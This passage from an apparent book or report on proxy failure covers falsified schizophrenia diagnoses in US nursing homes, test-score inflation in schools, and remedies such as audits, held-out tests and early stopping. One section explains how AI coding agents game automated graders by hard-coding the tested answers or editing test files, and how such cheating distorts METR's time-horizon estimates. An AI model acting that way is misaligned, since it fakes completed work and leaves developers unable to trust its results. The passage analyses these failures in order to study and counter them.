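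Staff sometimes give residents with dementia antipsychotic drugs, which can sedate them, to make their behaviour easier to manage. The drugs increase the risk of death in elderly people with dementia. CMS therefore publishes the percentage of residents who take them, but leaves out residents with schizophrenia, for whom the drugs are a standard treatment.

Suppose 20 of a home's 100 residents take antipsychotics and none has schizophrenia. The home's rate is 20 per cent. If staff record a diagnosis of schizophrenia for ten of the 20, the measure excludes those residents and the rate falls to 10 out of 90, or 11 per cent, even though all 20 still take the drugs.

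The US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) reported in 2022 that unsupported diagnoses of schizophrenia in nursing homes rose by 194 per cent between 2015 and 2019. It counted a diagnosis as unsupported if a home had reported it to CMS but it did not appear in the resident's Medicare records. In 2019 the problem was concentrated in 99 homes, where at least a fifth of the residents had such a diagnosis. Skilled Nursing News' *Remaining ‘High and Unchanged’ For A Decade, OIG Report Slams Nursing Home* (2022) describes a five-star home that reported 36 residents with schizophrenia, only three of whom had a matching Medicare claim. A missing claim doesn't prove that a diagnosis is false, since the resident may have had no recent treatment for it. But schizophrenia rarely begins in old age, so a rapid increase among nursing home residents is hard to explain medically.

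Inspectors' interviews with staff give clearer evidence of motive. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia to Mask the Misuse* (2026) reviewed inspections of 40 homes from 2018 to 2021. At one home, the director of nursing admitted that staff routinely added a schizophrenia diagnosis when the home's antipsychotic rate was high. At another, a nurse practitioner added the diagnosis to dozens of records in one day. Some companies told staff to use it for anyone who had one of more than 200 listed conditions, including alcoholism and epilepsy. Staff also changed accurate reports that they had already sent to CMS, presenting the changes as corrections.

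In one home, the reported antipsychotic rate fell from over 80 per cent to 5 per cent within a few years, as staff systematically added schizophrenia diagnoses. Suppose a home had 100 residents, 80 of whom took antipsychotics. If none of them stopped, staff would have to record schizophrenia for 79 of the 80 to bring the rate down to about 5 per cent.

The false records also affected care. Pharmacists review each resident's medicines at least once a month and are supposed to question any antipsychotic that lacks a proper justification, but a diagnosis of schizophrenia provides one. Some residents with dementia did not receive suitable treatment for their dementia, and staff sometimes attributed symptoms of acute illnesses, such as infections, to schizophrenia. Most of the families could not object because the homes had not told them.

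HHS OIG chose the 40 inspections partly because they had found problems of this kind, so the sample can't show how common the practice is. According to HealthDay's *Nursing Homes Accused of False Diagnoses to Hide Drug Use*, the industry's trade association made the same objection. The increase between 2015 and 2019 is better evidence of a wider problem, although it was concentrated in a small minority of the country's roughly 15,000 homes.

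Homes could also lower their rate honestly by prescribing a different drug. The share of long-stay residents receiving some kind of psychotropic drug stayed at about 80 per cent from 2011 to 2019, according to a summary of the 2022 report by the patient-safety organisation ECRI. Antipsychotic use fell over that period, but use of anticonvulsants, which the measure did not count, rose. Some residents will have taken anticonvulsants for epilepsy or nerve pain. If others were given them as a substitute sedative, the measure changed which drug they took but not how their home dealt with distress.

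### Why audits cannot correct both problems

False reporting and diverted effort can produce the same rating but affect residents differently. For example, two care homes might each spend five hours on routine and five on responding, then both get a rating of 8 after reporting eight hours of routine. If the first home changed only its report, wellbeing there stays at 5. If the second moved three hours from responding to routine, wellbeing there falls to 4.

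An audit would expose the first home but clear the second, because the second home's records are accurate. If the first home still needs a rating of 8 after the audit, it may start doing what it had only claimed to do, and its residents would then lose three hours of attention. To help the second home's residents, the regulator would have to find a way to measure or protect responding, or make less depend on the rating.

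The example understates the harm a false report can do, because the first home's report only misled families. The schizophrenia diagnoses were worse, since doctors and pharmacists relied on the same records. Checking those records was clearly the right response in that case, and CMS has concentrated on it.

### Audits, claims data and the position in 2026

CMS began routine audits of schizophrenia diagnoses in January 2023. If a home fails an audit, CMS cuts its quality rating to one star for six months, which lowers its overall rating by a star, and removes its antipsychotic figure from the public website for a year. A home that admits the problem before the audit starts may get a lighter penalty.

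CMS then changed the measure. As its *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) explains, since 28 January 2026 CMS has combined the homes' own reports with insurance records, which show prescriptions that the homes missed and diagnoses that nobody treated. On the data available in 2025, this raised the national antipsychotic rate from 14.64 to 16.98 per cent. The increase reflects more than false diagnoses, because the old method also missed drugs that residents took outside a seven-day window.

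AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide*, from the industry's trade association, reports that the correction introduced a new error by wrongly including some residents with a genuine history of schizophrenia in the January figures. CMS fixed this in April and said it had made little difference to the ratings.

The scale of the remaining problem is uncertain. Connole reports in the trade press that audits were affecting the quality ratings of less than 1 per cent of homes in March 2026. This is limited reassurance because CMS does not appear to have audited every home. A spokesman told McKnight's Long-Term Care News only that the agency had contacted "hundreds". The penalties also expire, so homes that failed an audit in 2023 may no longer appear in the figure. HHS OIG lists all three of its 2026 recommendations as not yet implemented, including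 one to look for homes that often change past reports.

CMS also regularly raises the number of points that a home needs for each quality star. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User’s Guide for July 2026 Refresh* reports that CMS raised the thresholds for July 2026 by half of the average improvement in scores since January 2025. This keeps homes from drifting up to five stars together, but it assumes that higher scores reflect better care. If scores rose partly because other homes improved their paperwork, an honest home can lose a star even though its care hasn't changed.

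### Evidence that published ratings helped

CMS began publishing quality measures nationally in 2002, before it introduced the stars. *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care* (Werner, Konetzka and Kruse, 2009) tested whether publishing some measures makes homes neglect the rest. It found that care improved afterwards on both published and unpublished measures. The unpublished measures improved most in homes that scored well or had improved a lot on the published ones. In low-scoring homes, they stayed the same or got worse.

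This roughly fits the ten-hour example if good homes could find extra hours and struggling ones could not. But Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, studied the same policy and found that published measures improved while unpublished ones deteriorated, as Holmstrom and Milgrom had feared. The two studies' results may differ because they covered different aspects of unpublished care. Together they suggest that publishing a score displaces unmeasured work in some homes, but not automatically.

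The star ratings have also remained informative. *Do Report Cards Predict Future Quality?* (Cornell, Grabowski and colleagues, 2019) compared patients who lived at different distances from highly rated homes, which helps to separate the effect of the home from the effect of which patients choose it. Patients who went to higher-rated homes had better outcomes, including lower mortality. Families were therefore better off using the ratings than ignoring them, despite the false diagnoses.

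### A trial of person-centred care

A controlled trial can measure how much residents gain when staff pay more attention to them as individuals, which star ratings can't. *Impact of person-centred care training and person-centred activities on quality of life* reports a trial that Ballard and colleagues ran from 2013 to 2015 in 69 UK nursing homes, with 847 residents who had dementia. The researchers randomly assigned homes either to continue their usual care or to adopt a programme called WHELD. The programme trained staff to adapt care and activities to each resident and to spend more time talking with them, and encouraged doctors to review antipsychotic prescriptions. Selected staff in each WHELD home kept the programme going after the training.

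After nine months, quality of life was 0.24 standard deviations better in the WHELD homes, agitation was 0.23 lower, and a broader score for psychiatric symptoms was 0.30 lower. Observers also recorded about 20 per cent more positive interactions between staff and residents. The gains were modest, but the researchers estimated that the programme cost less overall than usual care.

Carers answered the quality-of-life questions on residents' behalf, and those who had just taken part in a new programme may have given more hopeful answers. This bias is less likely to have affected the observed interactions. The trial also changed training, activities and prescribing reviews together, and it didn't record how many hours staff took from routine work. It is therefore good evidence that responsive care benefits residents, but a manager can't use it to work out how best to divide ten hours.

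Antipsychotic use was already low in both groups, and WHELD did not reduce it. If these homes had been in the United States, the antipsychotic measure would have shown no improvement.

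## Preparing for a predictable measure: school tests and automated graders

American schools know months in advance when the state will test their pupils, unlike nursing homes, which don't know when inspectors will arrive. Schools can also learn what to expect from past papers. States deliberately keep their tests similar from year to year so that they can tell whether schools are improving. If one year's mathematics test were mostly fractions and the next year's mostly geometry, a rise in scores might only mean that pupils are better at geometry than at fractions. But teachers can also see from this similarity which parts of the curriculum they can skip.

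Suppose a curriculum contains 100 skills and every pupil in a class knows the same 50 of them. If a test drew 40 skills at random each year, the teacher couldn't predict which ones to skip. But the class's score would typically be about 6 percentage points above or below 50%, depending on the draw, which could hide a real improvement of a few points. Testing the same 40 skills every year removes this noise.

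In spring 2026, New Jersey replaced tests in which every pupil answered the same questions with adaptive tests, which adjust their difficulty to each pupil's answers. It also set new pass marks to match standards it had revised in 2023. *Fewer than half of NJ third graders meet reading standards* (NJ Spotlight News, 2026) reports that officials warned against comparing the results directly with earlier years', so anyone who wants to know whether the state's schools improved between 2025 and 2026 will need another measure. The officials justified the adaptive tests by their precision and their effect on pupils' engagement, and did not mention teaching to the test.

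### Three ways to reach the same score

Score inflation is a rise in test scores beyond any rise in the knowledge the test is meant to represent. In the model M = G + ξ, the score M rises at least partly because the discrepancy ξ rises.

Suppose the state test always covers the same 40 of the 100 skills, and the state starts to reward schools for their scores. The table shows the percentage of skills that pupils know before the rewards and after three possible responses.

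| What the school does | 40 tested skills | 60 untested skills | All 100 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Moves time from untested skills to tested ones | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Adds time for tested skills only | 80 | 50 | 62 |
| Teaches everything better | 80 | 80 | 80 |

All three responses raise the test score from 50 to 80. If the school only reallocates existing time, all 30 points are inflation. If it adds time for the tested skills, pupils know more, but 18 of the 30 points are still inflation.

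Researchers detect score inflation with a held-out test, which measures the same knowledge but carries no rewards. A held-out test that sampled all 100 skills fairly would distinguish the three responses, with scores of 50, 62 and 80. If it covered only the 60 untested skills, the school that moved time around would score 30, which would understate what its pupils know.

Defenders of test-based accountability argue that schools should concentrate on tested content, provided they teach the broad skills behind the questions. This is reasonable if the 40 tested skills are the ones pupils most need. A school that gives up some minor topics to teach more children to read has probably helped its pupils, even though every skill counts equally in the table.

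### One district, two tests

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied a large, poor urban district that had recently replaced one commercial multiple-choice test, which they called Test C, with another, Test B. They promised to keep the district's identity secret. Another district had withdrawn weeks before the testing because it feared the political consequences of exposure.

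The researchers reported third-grade results in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national average for pupils in the seventh month of third grade and 0.1 represents one month of school. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in 1986, the last year of Test C. The median fell to 3.7 when the district introduced Test B, but recovered to 4.3 by 1990. That year the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools, and the median school scored 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986.

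Better evidence than this fall comes from about 750 pupils who took both tests in spring 1990. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th national percentile on Test B but at the 51st on Test C, after the researchers adjusted for the older test's outdated national averages. A real decline in learning could explain the fall over four years, but not the gap between the same pupils' scores on two tests in the same spring.

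Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B a few weeks after the official one. Their scores were within one month and two percentile points of their official scores, so lack of effort probably wasn't the main reason for the gap.

The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same mathematics as Test B but included open-ended questions. Because such questions are harder, they first gave both tests to pupils in two districts that didn't use Test B for accountability, to find out which scores were equivalent. Even after this adjustment, pupils in the district they were studying scored seven months lower on the new test than on Test B. These pupils had apparently learned mathematics in a way that depended on the style of the official test.

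The reading results were less consistent. The median school's score on Test C had fallen by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 pupils did about as well on Test C as on Test B. Reading scores on Test B had hardly risen since its introduction, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that evidence linking high stakes to inflation is thin, and notes that this study did not identify its district or tests. He blames inflation on cheating and lax test security. The secrecy is a weakness because nobody outside the project can check the results. The study also covered only one grade in one district. But if teachers had leaked the questions or corrected pupils' answers, scores should have dropped on the parallel form. Scores didn't drop, although practice on the official test may have hidden a small decline.

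### Texas and the national assessment

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared Texas's results on its own state test with its results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils across the country. Pupils in Texas had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected evaluations of teachers and principals, and sometimes their pay. The state published the questions after each test and wrote new ones for the next year, but kept the format and content very similar. NAEP carried no rewards or penalties for schools. It was also harder to prepare for, because each pupil answered only some of the questions, so the full test could cover more of the subject.

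Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the Texas state test rose by 0.31 standard deviations for white pupils and by up to 0.49 for black and Hispanic pupils. NAEP reading scores rose by only 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for black and Hispanic pupils, about the same as in the rest of the country. If NAEP measures the reading skills that Texas wanted to improve, only about 40 per cent of white pupils' gain on the state test was real. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP over four years. This was well above the national rise, but their gains on the state test were much larger.

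The two tests also showed different trends in the racial gap. By 1998, the gap between black and white pupils had narrowed on the state test and widened slightly on NAEP, so that the state test gap was about half the size of the NAEP gap. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time preparing for the state test because they were under the most pressure. The state test may also have been too easy for some of the strongest pupils, whose scores had little room to rise.

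In a separate study, about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texas schools took three other tests a few weeks after the state ones. Pupils who did well on the state mathematics test tended to do well on another mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46, but the correlation between school averages on the two tests was only 0.02. School averages on the three other tests were closely correlated with one another, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88.

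This is a serious problem for a state that rates schools by their scores. But with 20 schools, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. The schools were all in one part of Texas, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes an apparent conflict between Klein and colleagues' study and an earlier one, also from RAND, that presented Texas's gains on NAEP as a success. The earlier study compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues mainly compared two tests within Texas. Texas schools could have done well by national standards even if the state test exaggerated their progress.

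Neither the Texas study nor the one in the unnamed district could show exactly what teachers had taught. In *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, Jennings and Bearak (2014) analysed individual test questions and found that pupils did better on those about standards that had made up a larger share of the state test in earlier years. This suggests that teachers had concentrated on those standards, as we would expect if they used past papers to decide what to teach. But a standard might also appear often because it is central to the subject, and pupils might know it better for the same reason.

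### Houston's gains in 2026

Texas now uses a different test, called STAAR, and schools' results can determine who runs their district. If a school receives five failing ratings in a row, the state education commissioner can replace the district's elected board and superintendent (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Houston's schools have been under state control for three years.

Houston ISD's *NES Students Saw Largest STAAR Gains in 2026* reports results for the New Education System (NES), the reform programme of the district's superintendent, Mike Miles. Between spring 2023 and spring 2026, the share of pupils who met grade-level standards in reading and mathematics rose by 15 percentage points in NES schools and by about 4 points in the others.

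The improvement may well be real, but it was measured on the rewarded test. Defender Network reports that Houston's fourth-grade NAEP scores improved in 2024, but that was too early to confirm most of the rise. Only 30 of the 152 Houston schools in that sample belonged to the NES, and NAEP doesn't publish scores for individual schools, so it would be hard to tell from NAEP whether those schools had improved more than the others.

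Another test may offer some support. Citizen Portal's *NWEA presents winter MAP data showing above‑average growth for HISD students* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a board meeting, reports that Houston's pupils improved more on the MAP tests than pupils in a comparison group of 22 large urban districts. This would be encouraging if the district's schools had no incentive to prepare for MAP. But an AI-generated summary is a weak source, and this one gives results for the whole district.

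### Gains on a test nobody was coaching for

The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in January 2002, required every American state to test pupils each year and penalise schools that made too little progress. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, used NAEP scores to check whether pupils had learned more as a result.

Some states had already introduced similar accountability systems in the 1990s, so the law changed less for them. Dee and Jacob measured how far each state's scores departed from their earlier trend after 2002, then compared states new to accountability with those that already had it. If, for example, the experienced states ended up 4 points above their earlier trend and the new ones 11 points above theirs, they would attribute the extra 7 points to the law. This comparison removes the effect of anything that raised scores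 equally everywhere, such as a national change in how schools taught mathematics.

By 2007, the estimated effect on fourth-grade mathematics was 7.2 points, or 0.23 standard deviations. Pupils at both the 10th and 90th percentiles gained, and the gain at the 90th was only about 4 points smaller, so schools had not simply concentrated on pupils close to the pass mark. The average effect on eighth-grade mathematics was smaller, at 0.10 standard deviations, and not statistically significant, although low-achieving pupils showed clearer gains. Dee and Jacob found no reliable effect on fourth-grade reading.

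The estimates could still be wrong if something else changed at the same time in only one group of states. Dee and Jacob looked for differences in poverty, income and the exclusion of weak pupils from NAEP, and found nothing that would explain the results. Schools had no incentive to prepare pupils for NAEP, so the gain in fourth-grade mathematics is good evidence that accountability can raise achievement.

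Test scores can be inflated even when pupils make real gains, for example, when a school adds time for tested skills without cutting anything else. Dee and Jacob also describe an earlier study by Jacob, which found that accountability raised scores on Chicago's own tests, but that younger pupils made no similar gains on a low-stakes state exam.

The evidence that achievement suffered when the pressure eased is weaker. Michigan Public's *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID* (2026) reports on the Education Scorecard, an annual analysis by researchers at Stanford and Harvard. The analysis finds that mathematics achievement rose steadily from 1990 to 2013 and then began to fall, around the time the federal government released 38 states from the law's penalties. The researchers list the decline of accountability as one of two possible explanations but don't claim it was the cause.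 The law also can't explain why scores were already rising in the 1990s.

Preparation can even make a test more informative. *Stakes and Signals*, a study from Brazil, compared similar pupils who took the same test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for leading universities. The gap between rich and poor pupils was wider on the entrance exam, perhaps because wealthy pupils had prepared more. Yet the entrance exam scores predicted pupils' performance at university better. Some of the preparation may have taught pupils things they later needed, or the low-stakes scores may have partly reflected how hard pupils tried.

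### How to separate real gains from inflated ones

Let g be the real gain in knowledge, i the inflation on the rewarded test, and h any change in the held-out score that doesn't come from the gain in knowledge. The rewarded score rises by g + i and the held-out score by g + h, so the difference between the two gains is i − h, which equals the inflation only if h is zero.

h can differ from zero if the held-out test leaves out skills that really improved, if pupils start taking it less seriously, or if different pupils take it. A constant lack of effort does not matter, because it cancels out like the constant error of the nursery scale. For this reason, Klein and colleagues were more confident about changes in NAEP scores than they would have been about a single year's results.

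A difference between pass rates is not by itself evidence of inflation. McGrath (2026) points out in *Comparing States' Standards for Proficiency in Math and Reading* that some states report 65 or 70 per cent of pupils as proficient and others only 30 per cent, partly because they set different thresholds. A state could therefore have a much higher pass rate on its own test than on NAEP without any teaching to the test.

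Pass rates can also exaggerate progress. Suppose the pass mark is 50, and 15 of a school's 100 pupils improve from 48 to 52. The pass rate rises by 15 percentage points, but the average score rises by only 0.6. Houston's 15-point rise could therefore reflect large gains by many pupils or small gains by those near the threshold. Standardised gains in average scores, which Klein and colleagues used, avoid this problem.

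Scores can rise without any change in what teachers do. Education Next's *Admissions Officers Beware* examines nine Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school pupils take for university credit. Scores on all nine rose between 2021 and 2025, and each exam's largest increase came in the year a new scoring method was first used for it. The article concludes that standards had probably slipped. An official of the programme replied that the exams had not changed, but this doesn't rule out a more generous conversion of marks into final scores.

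The questions on a held-out test determine which problem it can detect. For *Myths of Official Measurement*, Singh and Berg (2024) gave pupils in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh some of the same questions as the official assessment, but under independent supervision. Official records showed about twice the achievement found in the supervised test. Since the pupils and questions were the same, narrow teaching could not explain the gap, which pointed to false reporting. The gap was smaller in grades with several versions of the test and outside graders. To detect narrow teaching, researchers need different questions about the same subject, as in the study by Koretz and colleagues. Test designers can also build a check into the rewarded test itself.

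### When a program does the grading

Developers often train AI agents to write software by having a program grade the results. The agent receives a task, edits some code, and earns a reward of 1 for any code that passes a fixed set of tests.

Suppose the agent must write a function that gives the number of days in any month, and the tests check only January, April and February 2024. The agent could write a correct function. It could also write one that returns 31, 30 and 29 for those three months and fails for all the others. If it can edit the test files, it could make the tests always pass. All three solutions earn the full reward.

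Training can make such tricks common even if the agent rarely uses them at first. Suppose an honest attempt at a difficult task succeeds 30 per cent of the time, a trick passes the tests 90 per cent of the time, and the agent starts by using the trick in 5 per cent of its attempts. Under the simple update used earlier for majority voting, the agent would use the trick in more than half of its attempts after 14 steps. The pass rate would rise from 33 to 63 per cent, while the share of attempts that honestly solved the task would fall from 28.5 to about 13 per cent. A developer who saw only the pass rate would think the agent was rapidly improving.

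Such behaviour also makes a finished model difficult to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 METR gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours. For each estimate, METR used a different method to score attempts in which the model had cheated, and it considered none of the estimates robust.

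Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks. It solves 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on the other 30. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40 per cent, which is less than half. Counting it as success gives 70 per cent, and excluding the cheating attempts gives 57 per cent.

None of these choices is clearly right. Counting all cheating as failure could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out is fair only if the tasks it cheated on were no harder for it than the others.

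A benchmark can also mislead without any cheating. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems widely used to compare models. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

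Faulty tests lower the scores of agents that solve problems properly. This would happen even if nobody tried to raise the scores, so it is an example of what John and colleagues call open proxy failure. Prior exposure raises scores, as it would for pupils who had already practised on the exact questions. The two faults combine when a test accepts only one of several correct solutions and a model saw that solution in training. That model has an advantage over one that works out a different correct solution.

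Deliberate exploitation is different because the agent satisfies the grader without doing the task. Repairing tests that reject correct solutions would not prevent it. Writing new problems would deal with prior exposure, but an agent that could edit the old test files could probably edit the new ones too. An exploit gets the same score as an honest solution, so someone has to look at what the agent did to recognise it.

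### Teachers, pupils and trained agents

Teachers who drop untested topics to improve their school's rating are an example of adversarial failure, but most of them also want their pupils to learn. Like the carer who values residents' wellbeing as well as her bonus, a teacher may keep teaching a useful topic that is never tested. Pupils have their own reasons to learn, since some will need the mathematics later. These goals existed before the test and limit how far teachers and pupils will go to raise the score.

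An agent may have no such independent restraint, because training on scores helped shape its behaviour. If a trick earned rewards throughout training, the agent may use it on new tasks even when nobody is rewarding it. A teacher who no longer faces penalties can return to the neglected topics next term, but an agent will usually need more training to change its behaviour. But language models also learn from human writing and from training intended to discourage cheating, which may stop an agent from using a trick that would have earned it a reward.

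However, score inflation is easier to test for in agents than in pupils. Koretz and colleagues had to worry that taking the official test had given pupils practice for the parallel one. A developer can avoid this problem by running the same agent on the original tests and on altered ones, clearing its memory between runs.

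## Remedies against proxy failure and what each one costs

People can change the measure, for example by altering an agent's tests. They can also keep the measure but optimise it less strongly, discourage behaviour that strays too far from what they already trust, or rely more on judgement. These remedies work against different mechanisms of proxy failure, and most require some knowledge of the goal, which people who rely on a proxy usually lack.

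### Combining several measures

A school rating based half on reading and half on arithmetic gives no weight to science, art or sport. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, argues that even a crude measure of a neglected subject, such as hours of art lessons, would make schools less likely to drop that subject. Designers who use this remedy need a fairly complete list of what matters, but they don't have to measure every item well.

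Several measures of the same thing also reduce the effect of chance. Suppose each of k measures equals the goal plus two errors, one that all the measures share and one of its own. If the shared error has a variance of S, each separate error has a variance of E, and the errors are independent of one another, then the error in the average has a variance of

S + E/k

With S = 4 and E = 9, a single measure has an error variance of 13. Averaging nine measures reduces it to 5, but adding more can't bring it below 4. The nursery's managers might average scores for punctuality, tidiness and children's progress. But if the room leaders fill in all three forms, a leader who exaggerates on one will probably exaggerate on the others.

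Raising an average of nine measures by one point takes a nine-point gain in one measure or a one-point gain in all nine. Averaging therefore gives people less reason to exploit a weakness in one measure and more reason to look for a weakness that all of them share. Manheim gives the example of testing pupils in more subjects, which does nothing to prevent cheating in exams. Designers also have to protect each new measure, and staff may become less sure what to concentrate on.

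Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining measures as a subject for future research. Their results on tails imply that how the measures are combined would matter. Suppose three measures have independent errors, each of which exceeds x with probability 1/x². One measure has an error above 100 in 1 case in 10,000. The average of the three does so in about 1 case in 30,000, because one very large error is enough to raise it. The median does so in about 1 case in 33 million, because two of the errors must be large at once. However, a funder who used the median would give a scientist no credit for being outstanding on only one of the three measures.

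Manheim also recommends trying to game a measure before adopting it. If a school planned to reward teachers for hours in the classroom, testing the measure this way would reveal that they could cut back on lesson preparation. The school might then prescribe hours for preparation and every other useful activity, but teachers would lose the freedom to divide their time according to what their classes need.

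### Secret measures and unannounced checks

Keeping a measure secret stops people from preparing for it. Manheim thinks secrecy can work when people understand the goal, as pupils do when they know the syllabus but not the exam questions. Secrecy becomes less effective as people notice who gets rewarded and work out why. It also gives power to those who know the measure, who may leak it or want good results themselves. Choosing the measure after the fact, or weighting its parts at random, also makes gaming harder, but people may reasonably think this is unfair.

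Unannounced audits are a remedy for false reporting. Suppose a room leader gains £500 by falsifying the punctuality records undetected, but loses £2,000 if an audit exposes the fraud. If p is the chance of exposure, falsifying pays on average when 500(1 − p) > 2,000p, or when p is below 20 per cent. The managers would therefore have to audit at least one room in five. If an audit had only a 50 per cent chance of detecting false records, they would have to audit at least two in five. A larger penalty would allow fewer audits, but a mistaken finding would harm an honest leader more.

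An unannounced visit can still be predictable. American nursing homes tended to raise staffing around their yearly inspections, presumably because they could guess roughly when the inspectors would come. Regulators could make the timing unpredictable by giving every home a one-in-twelve chance of an inspection each month, however recent the last one was. About 12 per cent of homes would then go two years without a visit, which may be too long for homes with dangerous faults.

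A held-out measure can reveal that the rewarded score has diverged from the goal, whatever the cause, as long as the measure doesn't share that score's weakness. But it stops being held out once someone uses it to select a model. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a model and keeps the one with the best held-out score. If chance errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's score will on average be about 3.7 points too high. The developer would need another measure to find out how good the chosen model is.

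Schools often lack a suitable held-out test. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, note that NAEP, the usual check on American state tests, covers only three grades and isn't given every year. Its scores are on a different scale from the state tests, and schools may exclude different pupils from it.

People also disagree about how closely the two results should match. After No Child Left Behind became law, a panel advising NAEP's governing board proposed that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, since the tests differ in format and difficulty. By that standard, NAEP would have confirmed the reading gains of a group of Texas pupils who improved about three times as much on the state test as on NAEP. Koretz and Béguin object that skill with a particular format is rarely part of what anyone wants pupils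 to learn, so if pupils do worse when the format changes, the original score was probably misleading.

### Unfamiliar questions inside the test

Koretz and Béguin propose adding questions to the rewarded test itself to check for score inflation, which they trace to details that recur from year to year. They define a detail's test weight as how much the score changes when pupils get better at it, and its inference weight as how much it matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. Inflation can occur when a detail has a high test weight but a low inference weight.

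A test-preparation book for a Massachusetts exam told pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because the exam's questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally had whole-number answers. Koretz and Béguin call this coaching. It differs from reallocation, in which teachers move time from untested topics to tested ones. Coaching distorts the scores on the tested topics themselves, whereas reallocation may leave those scores accurate even though the total misrepresents how well pupils know the subject.

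A test could detect coaching by including a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 2 and 3, where the memorised ratios are useless. It could detect reallocation by including a question on a topic it usually omits. The table gives invented percentage scores for pupils with no special preparation and for two schools.

| Pupils | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| No special preparation | 60 | 52 |
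| School A | 80 | 72 |
| School B | 80 | 55 |

The unfamiliar questions are 8 points harder for unprepared pupils, so school A's gap of 8 points shows no inflation. School B's gap of 25 points suggests that its score on the familiar questions is 17 points too high. Without the first row, the state could still tell that school B's scores were 17 points more inflated than school A's, but not whether school A's were inflated too.

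To get the first row, the state can start including the unfamiliar questions in the test's first year, before anyone has prepared for it. But the designers won't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit, and the new questions may become familiar too. To delay that, Koretz and Béguin suggest preparing several sets at the start and using a different one each year.

Adding the unfamiliar questions later lets designers study preparation books first, but by then there may be no unprepared pupils for comparison. Repeating some questions every year, the usual way to keep scores comparable, doesn't solve this. If teachers have coached pupils on the repeated questions, higher scores on them will look like real learning, and the unfamiliar questions will seem harder than they are. A state could include some unfamiliar questions from the start and add others later, if the test has room.

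It could also give both kinds of question to pupils elsewhere who don't take the official test, but their schools would have little to gain from taking part, and their curriculum might differ. The pupils also may not try hard. Koretz and Béguin describe a high-school trial in which most pupils left hard written questions blank.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports three pilot studies on mathematics tests in three grades, where researchers had already documented score inflation. The unfamiliar questions worked as expected, despite severe biases that made inflation harder to find. The results support using such questions to detect inflation, but don't show that teachers change how they teach when tests include them.

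Checks of this kind have to continue after the rewards begin. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), part of a standard reference work, endorses the earlier conclusion that evidence of validity from low-stakes testing isn't enough to justify using a test for accountability.

Unfamiliar questions are easier to produce for software agents. A program that grades the days-in-a-month function could choose the months and years at random, so an agent that had memorised three answers would usually fail unless it could edit the tests.

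### Stopping before the goal declines

When nobody can improve the proxy, an alternative is to limit how hard it is optimised. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why optimising a proxy often helps at first and then does harm, and derives a rule for when to stop.

Suppose a cleaning robot has ten minutes to divide between a kitchen and a bathroom, and at first uses only two in each. The bathroom is dirtier, so the owner's goal is x + 2y, where x is minutes in the kitchen and y is minutes in the bathroom. But the programmed reward is 2x + y. The quickest way to raise the reward is to add two minutes in the kitchen for every minute added in the bathroom. Once all ten minutes are allocated, the robot can raise its reward only by moving time from the bathroom to the kitchen.

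| Stage | Kitchen | Bathroom | Reward | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Ten minutes in use | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| Highest reward | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

On a graph of x against y, the reward and the goal increase fastest in directions about 37 degrees apart, so a step in the reward's direction also serves the goal. At the boundary of what is possible, the robot has to turn and move along the edge, which can lead away from the goal. Real tasks have far more dimensions, because each coordinate is how often the agent takes a particular action in a particular situation, but the set of achievable combinations still has flat faces and corners.

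Each turn also makes progress on the reward slower. In the example, the reward rises by 2.24 per unit of distance before the turn and by 0.71 after it. Karwowski and colleagues prove that training should stop when this rate falls below

|R| sin θ

where |R| is the steepest possible rate, here 2.24, and θ is the largest angle that the designers think possible between reward and goal. For 37 degrees the threshold is about 1.34, so training stops at the turn, with the goal at 14. If the designers wrongly believed that the angle was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would be 0.58. Training would then continue to the end, and the goal would fall to 10.

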